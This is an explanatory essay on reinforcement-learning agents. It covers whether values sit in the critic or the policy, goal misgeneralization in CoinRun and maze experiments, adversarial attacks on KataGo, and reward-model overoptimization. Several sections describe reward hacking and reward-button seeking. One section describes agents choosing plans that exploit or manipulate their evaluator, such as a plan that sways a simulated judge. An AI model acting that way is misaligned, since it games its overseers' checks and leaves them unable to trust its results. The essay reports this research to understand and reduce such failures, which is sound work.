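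On one view, the agent's values sit in the critic, and the policy mainly shortens the search for good plans. Training teaches the policy to propose plans that the critic will score highly, so the outcomes the critic favours show what the agent is working towards. The household robot's policy preferred to carry a full glass quickly, but the robot rejected that action after looking one step ahead. On this view, the preference for hurrying was a poor suggestion from the policy and never one of the robot's values.

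The other view is that reward and critic shape the policy during training, and that the policy then has motives of its own. Its best-known statement is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to the bin, such as one that makes it grab trash when trash comes into view. In Turner's words, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Later the robot discovers the button and could press it. But the presses have strengthened computations about trash, not about the button, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would want to.

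Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects gets as much reward as one that seeks reward itself. He adds that evolution selected for leaving many descendants, yet having many descendants isn't what people care about most.

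The actor's update rule shows why experience matters here. The rule uses only the errors that follow actions the agent has taken. Suppose the simplest kind of actor has two options, to keep working with probability 0.9999 or to press the button with probability 0.0001. It has about a 90 percent chance of going 1,000 steps without a press, and in that case no update contains any information about what a press would bring. But if it presses once and the error is 100, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of pressing to more than 99.9 percent. (PPO would limit the size of that step.)

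Turner therefore recommends keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing would do. A robot that cares about trash might then avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer puts trash away.

### Replies to Turner

Some researchers reply that reward and the intended task rarely match exactly. When people rate an AI's answers, for example, the AI can almost always score slightly higher by predicting which answer they will rate highest than by trying to give the best one. Over a long training run, those small advantages could favour a policy that aims for high ratings. This is plausible for an AI that understands its raters well. The effect's strength depends on whether the AI ever tries the higher-rated answers during training, and an AI that already cares about the task might avoid trying them.

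In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO that train a policy without a world model. An answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), an online discussion of his argument, disputes even this narrower claim. It describes a machine with two levers, where the left one gives more reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if someone freezes the network's weights and swaps the levers. A second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. Trained with the same method over many swaps, it learns to change levers after about five failures, and it still does this when its weights are frozen.

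The second network behaves as if it were calculating the probability of a swap. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the chance that the levers have just been swapped is 2 percent. Each failure is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely after a swap as before one. The odds of a swap are therefore 0.02/0.98 × 2.33⁴ ≈ 0.6 after four failures and 1.4 after five, so changing levers is justified only after the fifth failure.

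The example shows that training without a world model can produce a policy that follows reward when it acts. Since the frozen network has no separate critic, whatever guides its choices must be in the policy. But the example doesn't show that the network wants reward for its own sake. It would make the same choices if it wanted to pull the better lever and used past rewards only as evidence of which lever was better.

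Agents that plan are a harder case for Turner. AlphaZero's search, for example, chooses moves by their predicted results, and the result of the game is its reward. Herd argues in the same discussion that capable agents with world models will pursue reward more consistently than people do, unless their designers take great care to prevent it. He thinks people pursue reward too, but badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of perfect experiences. Herd thinks they refuse because the thought of abandoning their families is vivid enough to outweigh the promised pleasure. But someone who refuses for that reason is acting on predicted rather than actual reward, since the machine would have delivered more reward.

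Turner has since said he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. A language model is trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that mainly pursues its reward signal.

Part of the dispute comes from using one word for two processes. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) separates learning, which changes the agent, from choosing actions. An agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, whereas people do both at once. Training increases reward, but the trained agent may pursue something else, so researchers have to test what it pursues.

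### What stores the refusal of heroin?

One reader objected to Herd's theory with the example of someone who has never taken heroin and doesn't want to, even though it would strongly excite their reward system. The reader concluded that the person's preferences can't be in the critic, and that the refusal must be stored in the actor as a result of everything the person has learned so far.

As it stands, the objection rests on a confusion between reward and the critic's learned estimate. The drug's reward would be large, but this person's critic has never learned from that reward, so its estimate can still be low.

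A critic can also produce the refusal if the person thinks about the consequences. Suppose the person's world model predicts a 30 percent chance that trying heroin leads to addiction, and the critic scores a life of addiction at −40. The forecast for the high starts at 0, so trying the drug scores 0 + 0.3 × (−40) = −12, compared with 0 for declining. With a reward of 50 per dose and a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast for the high rises to 5 after one dose, 9.5 after two and 13.55 after three. If the predicted risk and the score for addiction stay the same, the score for taking the drug again becomes −7, then −2.5, then +1.55. After three doses, the person would therefore choose a fourth.

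But many people refuse without any such calculation. Taking heroin never occurs to them, so the critic has no plan to score. Their refusal is in the policy, which gives the action almost no probability. Erasing the critic's low score for a life of addiction would not change their behavior, though it would remove the main reason to refuse for someone who thinks the decision through. A former addict may also rely on the policy. The critic may still predict a strong high, but the person has learned to take a route home that avoids the dealer.

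The reader's more careful version of the objection therefore still holds. A policy learned from the critic's past signals can lead to behavior that the critic's new signals would contradict if the person tried the drug. Herd largely accepts this. He thinks the critic still controls behavior because it trained the policy, apart from errors in how the policy generalises. This leaves open how large those errors can be.

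### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues found an actor and a critic that had generalised in different ways. They used PPO to train an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward, 10. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

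The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels while pursuing the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since it had always been for getting the coin, but in every training level going right also led to the coin.

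Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view, to find out what the critic had learned. The critic's forecast was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An analysis of which pixels influenced the forecast highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. High forecasts near the wall had been accurate during training, when an agent that got to the wall was also close enough to get the coin.

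To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall passable. The critic's forecast was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there, or gone back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Although the actor and critic shared the same image-processing layers, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

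If the wall had been solid, nobody watching the agent could have told the two goals apart. A planner that used this critic to score predicted positions would probably have gone to the passable wall and stayed beside it, while the policy acting alone ran past it, and neither would have gone back for the coin.

The result counts against reading an actor's goals from its critic. It is weaker evidence about agents that compare predicted outcomes, because this agent never consulted its critic while playing. A defender of the first view can argue that a planner using the critic would have overridden the actor's habit of moving right, but the planner would still have missed the coin because the critic was also wrong.

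### Is moving right a goal or a habit?

Running through a wall may seem more like a habit than a goal, and Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to tell the difference. They compare how probable the agent's path would be under two descriptions. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward, though not necessarily the one it was trained on. In the second, it is a "device" that responds to its observations by fixed rules. Under their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the first description fits its path better on average.

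They tested this on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location a 99.99 percent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7 percent for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths with simple rules, so the test supports the definition but doesn't show what the CoinRun agent was doing. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

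Other experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to one game. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept running there after the researchers moved the cheese. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, and later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases.

In the last experiment, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. After training, when there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Collecting keys had come to work like a goal in itself, perhaps because keys came earlier and more often than the reward they made possible.

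### What reduced the failure

Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, and more random levels reduced it further. A few clear counterexamples may be enough to make a shortcut earn less reward than the intended goal. When the researchers gradually enlarged the region around the maze corner where the cheese could appear, the mouse kept using location as its guide until the region was quite large. The two results aren't directly comparable, but cheese near the corner contradicts "go to the corner" much less than a coin in the middle of a level contradicts "go right".

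This remedy requires designers to know, or guess, which coincidence the agent has picked up. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to do without that knowledge in *CoinRun*. They first trained an agent the way Langosco and colleagues had and compared it with a simple program that always went right, sometimes jumping. Their own method, ACE, used images from 50 new levels, with no reward given there, to produce two guesses at what the reward could have been for: getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end. In one version, the agent pursued the average of the two. In the other, a person picked the right guess after seeing one example image for each, and the agent then trained on that guess. Each agent played 50,000 new levels with the coin placed at random.

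| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both guesses | 65.42% |
| ACE, guess chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than the program. Armstrong and colleagues think this may be because it avoided monsters and other dangers, and they show it jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline. They found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so their actor may have kept a weak tendency to move towards it.

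These results confirm the failure and suggest that one piece of human feedback can help a lot when the possible goals are already clear. ACE is proprietary to the lead author's company, which makes the improvement harder for others to check. Armstrong and colleagues didn't repeat the tests of the critic, so the evidence that the actor and critic had different goals still comes from the original experiment.

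### Cheese inside the maze network

In 2023, Turner, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied the internals of one of the maze networks from this research. During training, the cheese was somewhere in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how close the cheese was to the mouse's route. The network seemed to have two goals whose influence depended on the situation.

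The researchers found 11 channels, which are grids of numbers inside the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could then change the mouse's behavior without retraining the network. In one test, they recorded the network's internal numbers for the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly behaved as if the cheese were not there. In another, they raised a single number in one of the channels, at the position corresponding to a different part of the maze, and the mouse often headed there instead. This worked better for some places than for others, and the mouse was still drawn to the top right corner.

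These edits changed what the agent pursued without changing its reward or consulting a critic, which supports Turner's view that a policy can contain motives of its own. They are stronger evidence than the CoinRun behavior because the researchers intervened on the cause. But the researchers edited a layer that the actor and critic share, so the edits probably changed the critic's forecasts too. Both the actor and the critic can use the cheese's position as information, and it became a goal for the mouse because of how the policy turned that position into movement.

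The experiment also shows that engineers may be able to edit a policy directly if they can find the relevant numbers. That was manageable for cheese in a small maze but is much harder for something like honesty in a large language model. The 11 overlapping channels suggest that even a simple goal may not have a single location.

### Preferences inferred from a language model's choices

Most language models answer questions without a separate critic, so any preferences they show must come from the policy network. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published *Utility Engineering*, in which they tried to measure such preferences. They described two outcomes to a model, asked which it preferred, and repeated this for many pairs. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. The probability of choosing outcome a over outcome b is

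P(a over b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where μ (mu) is an outcome's average utility, σ (sigma) is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ (phi) converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If a model chooses a 84 percent of the time, the gap between the averages equals the square root in the formula. If it chooses a 60 percent of the time, the gap is only a quarter as large.

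The formula fitted larger models better. Their choices contained fewer cycles, in which a model chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. Linear probes could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal numbers. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that the value of a person's life depended on the country they lived in. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they become more capable, and that researchers should study and control these systems directly.

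The main criticism of the method is that it forces a choice. A model that values two lives equally still has to pick one, and a slight preference for a certain wording can look like a difference in value. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which correctly classes a model that always picks the first option as indifferent. But averaging over both orders doesn't remove a bias towards particular words. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in the format of survey questions often changed language models' answers.

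Consistent answers could also come from imitation. A model that has learned how a certain kind of person answers such questions will produce a fairly orderly ranking, whether or not the ranking guides anything it does. Probes that predict the ranking don't settle this, because a network can represent which option is better and still not act on it. A better test would be to change the internal numbers behind a preference, as in the maze, and measure whether the model then acts differently in tasks where it isn't asked what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* showed that further training could change the models' choices, but the evidence is much stronger for the models' answers than for what they would pursue as agents.

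### What would editing a critic change?

Suppose the household robot's designers want it to take better care of its battery, so they edit the critic to score charging highest. If the robot has finished training and acts on its policy alone, the edit doesn't change its behavior. It still goes to the charger 10 percent of the time, and would do so even if the designers deleted the critic. The same is true of a language-model agent whose developers used a critic only during training.

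If the robot plans, the edit takes effect at once, but the policy can still limit it. A robot that scores every possible action will choose to charge every time. If it instead samples four candidate actions from a policy that gives charging a 10 percent probability, the chance that charging is among them is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. In the other 66 percent of decisions, the robot can't choose charging, even though its critic now rates it highest. The designers would also have to change the policy or add charging to the candidates directly.

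Further training can pass the edit on to the policy. An actor-critic robot would gradually charge more often, because the edited critic would produce positive errors when it charged. A robot trained like AlphaZero would learn to imitate the choices its search makes. But the designers would need to freeze the edited critic during this training so that the old rewards don't undo the edit. They would then need to check the policy in situations where the old and new values lead to different actions.

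Inspecting a critic has similar limits. In CoinRun, the designers would have learned that the coin had no discernible effect on the critic's forecast, which is useful to know before releasing an agent. But they would also have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall. A critic's scores are good evidence of what a planning agent will choose among the options it considers, but if the agent acts from habit, designers have to test or examine the policy itself.

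## What goes wrong when an agent searches for the actions its value network rates highest?

An agent that plans with a value network relies most on the network's highest scores. Those scores are also the most likely to be too high, because an action can rank first either by being good or by being overrated. A longer search can help or harm the agent, depending on how large the network's errors are and which actions they affect.

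### How picking the highest score selects errors

Suppose the household robot compares several ways of carrying a glass, all worth 5. Its critic's scores are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The robot picks the action with the highest score, and that score depends on how many actions it compared.

| Candidates | Average error of the winner, in standard deviations | Average winning score | True value |
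|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.5 | 5 |

The robot loses nothing here, since every action is worth the same, but its forecast is far too high. If the actions differ in true value, part of the winner's lead is real. For true values and errors that are independent and normally distributed, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the real part. If the errors average 0,

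expected true value = average + (score − average) · T/(T + E)

where T is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. When the two variances are equal, half of the winner's lead is real. A longer search then still finds better actions on average, although the improvement is only half of what the scores suggest.

Search does harm when the critic is much less accurate about some actions than about others. Suppose the robot knows one ordinary plan, which is worth 5 and which the critic scores correctly. It also considers strange plans that are worth 0, such as sliding the glass along the floor, and the critic's errors about these have a standard deviation of 2. Each strange plan has about a 1 in 160 chance of scoring above 5. With 10 strange plans, the robot has a 6 percent chance of choosing one. With 100 the chance is 46 percent, and with 1,000 it is 99.8 percent.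 With the same critic, the average true value of the robot's choice falls from 4.7 to 2.7 and then to almost 0.

In practice, a value network's errors on different candidates are rarely independent. A thousand small variations on one route probably share most of their error, so they count as far fewer than a thousand independent candidates.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

The same effect can distort a critic while it is still learning. Q-learning moves the value of an action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

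target = r + γ · (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Suppose the next state offers ten actions that are all worth 0, and the errors in their Q values have a standard deviation of 1. The highest Q value is then 1.54 on average. With no reward and a discount of 0.9, the target averages 1.39 when it should be 0. The agent learns to overrate the action that led to this state, and that inflated value then enters the targets for earlier states.

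*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found substantial overestimation of this kind in DQN, a program that combined Q-learning with a deep network and played many Atari games at a human level. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the underlying errors in the value estimates can come from random events in the environment or from the limits of the network, and that taking the maximum turns either kind into an upward bias.

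Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and learns them from different experience. One set chooses the next action and the other scores it:

target = r + γ · Q_B(s′, the action with the highest Q_A)

A still tends to choose an action it overrates, but B's error for that action is independent of A's, so the target in the example averages 0, the correct value. The method can also produce estimates that are too low. If one action is worth 10 and another 8, and A picks the wrong one a fifth of the time, B's score for A's choice averages 9.6 instead of 10.

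Double DQN, the version of double Q-learning for deep networks, saves computation by using two copies of one network. The current copy chooses the action and an older copy scores it. Since the copies share most of their training, they also share many errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, for example, the overestimate falls only from 1.54 to 1.23. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) accordingly describes Double DQN as removing only part of the bias.

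A Q-learning agent that keeps acting also corrects its overestimates when it tries an overrated action, receives less reward than it predicted, and lowers the estimate. A planner that compares imagined outcomes gets no such correction before it acts.

### When the world model is wrong too

A planning agent's critic scores predicted outcomes, so a bad prediction can mislead the agent even if the critic is perfect. Prediction errors also accumulate. If a world model predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, it predicts all ten steps of a plan correctly only about 60 percent of the time.

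MuZero learns its world model from its own games. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well such a model can be used to evaluate other ways of playing. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the game actually gave.

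The predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact over short stretches and got worse over longer ones. Across all possible sequences of eight actions in the pole game and four actions in the other two, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. An agent with such a model can't find a better policy just by searching longer, because the model doesn't predict that the policy would be better.

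AlphaGo's experiments left open whether a policy network protects a search from errors as well as saving time, but the MuZero study comes closer to an answer. The researchers ran tree searches with and without the policy's probabilities, using either the learned model or the real rules of the game. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the critic's forecasts with random play inside the model. Without the policy's guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. In the pole game it worked somewhat, but much worse than search with the real rules. With guidance, search did modestly better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft games, but no better in Breakout.

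Another measurement in the pole game suggests why guidance helped. Guidance kept the search closer to the agent's usual actions, and the world model made smaller errors along the searched paths. The policy proposes actions that the agent has often taken, so the world model has learned from their results. The critic's forecasts should also be more accurate after these actions, because experience has corrected them most often there, but He and colleagues did not test this.

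This protection weakens as a search gets longer, because the policy's influence fades. A very long search can still reach actions that the model is wrong about. The evidence for the protection comes from only three simple games with no randomness.

### Superhuman Go programs with exploitable mistakes

Even in Go, where the search needs no learned world model, the value network can be badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversary programs to find mistakes in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Each adversary started from random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first weak versions and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, and it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

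The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It trained with 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The table gives its results against KataGo without the ban on early passing.

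| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo plays much better than the best humans. Running ten million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used 600, and human amateurs can beat it, so it didn't win by being good at Go. For most of a typical game, KataGo's value network predicted a win with more than 99 percent confidence, and this confidence often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

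KataGo's search steers it towards positions that its value network rates as wins, so the adversary only had to make some overrated positions available. A household robot has no opponent setting traps for it, but if its search covers enough strange plans, it can still find some that its value network overrates.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against the repaired network at 4,096 simulations per move.

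*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one of those two, a copy of KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The other addressed the suspicion that KataGo's type of network can't recognise large rings because it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

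| Defence | Simulations per move | Won by a newly trained ring adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. After the nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries. A separately trained adversary beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 simulations but in only 4 percent at 4,096. However, the adversary that won 42 percent at the highest setting took only about a quarter as much computing to train as the program it beat. Another adversary exploited a mistake that didn't involve rings, and won 91 percent of games at 512 simulations against the December 2023 network.

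Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending a program against one known attack takes few resources, but that the defense doesn't work against variations that people handle easily. They suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because a program that plays only itself is rarely pushed to explore such positions. These appear to be the latest published tests, and their newest network dates from May 2024, so a current version of KataGo may do better.

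### Searching for the highest score from a reward model

Researchers can test search more directly with language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and then look for responses that it scores highly. A reward model judges a finished response rather than predicting future reward, as a critic does, but searching for high scores causes the same problem with both.

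Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its scores counted as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used these either to pick the best of n responses or to train the policy with PPO. They measured how far the policy had moved from where it started with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if no probabilities have changed. For best-of-n it is approximately

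KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

PPO: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the true reward is 0.83 when the program picks from 10 responses, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

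If the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, the true reward would keep rising with the score instead of turning down. So at least some of the errors must be larger or more systematic among the responses the model scores highest, as with the robot's strange plans. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Surprisingly, a larger policy didn't make it noticeably worse.

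The downturn also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences. Removing the separate evaluator therefore doesn't remove the errors in what the policy learns from.

Recent experiments show similar limits with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each one, they looked for the number of responses, up to 8,192, at which the true reward peaked. They also proved an upper limit for a simplified setting with normally distributed rewards:

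gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the term with M, further search can't raise the limit, because the data contain too little information about which response is best. More data helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M from 2.5 to 3.6.

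The measured peaks fitted this square-root pattern closely. A logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the evidence supports sharply diminishing returns more strongly than it supports the exact formula.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked how a more trusted score declined after its peak in models trained by reinforcement learning to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On a test of difficult medical questions, the more trusted score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the score that training optimised kept rising and reached 72 percent. In a similar experiment on science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

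Optimisation does not always produce a rise followed by a fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that overrating every response by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking is still right. In other cases, optimisation raises the score without ever improving performance on the task. When an automatic procedure rewrote the instructions for a model that looked for defects, the share of its explanations that passed an AI judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model had adopted vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but it was no more precise at identifying defects.

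### Turner's argument against optimising for an evaluator

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner argues that designers should avoid one kind of agent altogether. The agent has an actor that proposes plans and an evaluator that grades them, and the actor's aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. The evaluator could be a critic or even a simulation of a wise person. Suppose the designers want the agent to make diamonds. The argument has five steps:

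1. The actor looks for the highest grade, whatever the reason for that grade.
2. The evaluator makes mistakes, and it grades some plans far higher than their results deserve.
3. A capable actor can consider so many plans that some of these are among them. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps. Even if only one in a billion fools the evaluator, that leaves 100 billion.
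4. The best misleading plan gets a higher grade than the best honest plan. The number of diamonds the agent can really make limits an honest grade, but not a mistaken one. A plan might, for example, include a message that manipulates the simulated person into giving top marks.
5. The actor therefore chooses a misleading plan unless the evaluator has no such mistakes, and Turner doubts that anyone can build an evaluator like that.

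The Go and reward-model experiments strongly support the second step. Whether the third step holds depends on how the agent searches. For example, a language-model agent that samples four commands from its policy will never encounter most misleading plans. The fourth step can fail if the evaluator's errors are small and similar for all plans, because searching longer then still improves the results.

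*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent in a complex environment tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that doesn't quite match what people want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. How well real agents fit those conditions is an open question.

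Turner's alternative is an agent that wants diamonds rather than a high grade from something that cares about diamonds. It would still predict and compare the results of its plans, but it would have no reason to look for a plan that only raises its own estimate, because such a plan produces no diamonds.

One reply is that this doesn't avoid the problem, because any capable planner needs some way to tell good plans from bad ones, and that part can be wrong too. A commenter on the essay argues that if AI systems can't do without planning, researchers will have to find a way to get its benefits safely. Turner answers that he objects to designs whose success depends on an evaluator with no exploitable errors, not to planning itself.

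Critics also point out that the agent's own values may be mistaken. If its concept of a diamond includes convincing fakes, it will make fakes without having to fool anyone. Turner's side can accept this and still argue that an agent that really values diamonds will make them, while an agent that seeks high grades fails even when its evaluator values exactly the right thing. But this comparison assumes that designers can give an agent the right value.

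The most promising part of Turner's case is about agents that can think about their own errors. Such an agent might notice that when a strange plan gets an extraordinary score, the score is more likely to be a mistake than to reflect the plan's true value. Suppose the robot knows that the true values of strange plans average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that its critic's errors about them have a standard deviation of 2. By the formula for the winner's true value, a strange plan with a score of 6 is really worth about 0.35, so the robot should choose the ordinary plan worth 5.

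But the robot has to estimate how unreliable its critic is, and that estimate can be wrong too. The agent also decides for itself what counts as a mistake, so it might consider a plan clever when its designers would call it an exploit. And an agent with a separate evaluator could make the same correction, so this kind of caution doesn't clearly require Turner's design. His argument is strong against a fixed evaluator with a nearly unlimited search, but weaker against agents that limit their search or allow for errors in their scores.

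### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

The simplest way to allow for errors is to train several critics and average their scores. If five critics have independent errors, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the error by more than half, so the highest-rated of 100 candidates is overrated by 1.12 standard deviations of a single critic's error instead of 2.51. If the errors of every pair of critics have a correlation of 0.5, it is overrated by 1.94.

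Critics trained on the same data usually share some errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier research which found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. In Go, the ring attack works against several programs by different developers, and using a different type of network didn't prevent it, so the programs in an ensemble might all make the same mistaken forecast.

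A pessimistic agent also lowers a plan's score when its critics disagree. Suppose five critics give a strange plan scores of 12, 9, 6, 2 and 1, and an ordinary plan 6, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The strange plan has the higher average, 6 against 5. But if the agent subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the strange plan gets 1.9 and the ordinary plan 4.4.

*From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism to best-of-n with a single reward model by lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses, the reverse of a curiosity reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, and that their pessimistic method does not. The guarantee assumes that the reward model is accurate on average over the responses the original policy would write.

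Pessimism is a drawback when an agent needs new ideas. The robot's critics may all have been trained without examples of putting a lid on the glass, and a pessimistic robot could reject the action for that reason alone.

### Staying near the policy, or not taking the maximum

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting point, for the same reason that MuZero's search benefits from its policy. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, this penalty worked like stopping the training early. It prevented some of the decline in true reward but did not give a higher true reward at the same distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

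Distance from the policy is also an imperfect measure of danger. As Wahi notes, even a small change can be dangerous if the policy already makes the mistake occasionally. If the reward model scores 1 percent of a model's responses too highly, a sample of 100 responses contains at least one of them 63 percent of the time.

Instead of taking the best option, an agent can also choose at random among good ones, such as the top tenth of the plans its policy would propose. No plan can then become more than ten times as likely as it was under the policy. If plans that the critic badly overrates make up one in 10,000 proposals, the agent chooses one at most once in 1,000 decisions. An agent that takes the highest score among 10,000 proposals has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one such plan, and will probably choose it. But when the critic is right, choosing at random gives worse results.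 With normally distributed values, a random choice from the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a related method that favours high scores without always taking the highest, and includes an algorithm for deciding how strongly to favour them. The method reduced exploitation of reward models and needed little extra computation. How strongly to favour high scores depends on how the score differs from the true reward, so someone still has to measure real quality in at least some cases.

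How much these bounds help depends on the policy. If the policy often proposes a harmful plan that the critic rates highly, choosing among its higher-rated proposals offers little protection. Ten small random choices in a row can also add up to a plan that the policy would almost never have produced as a whole.

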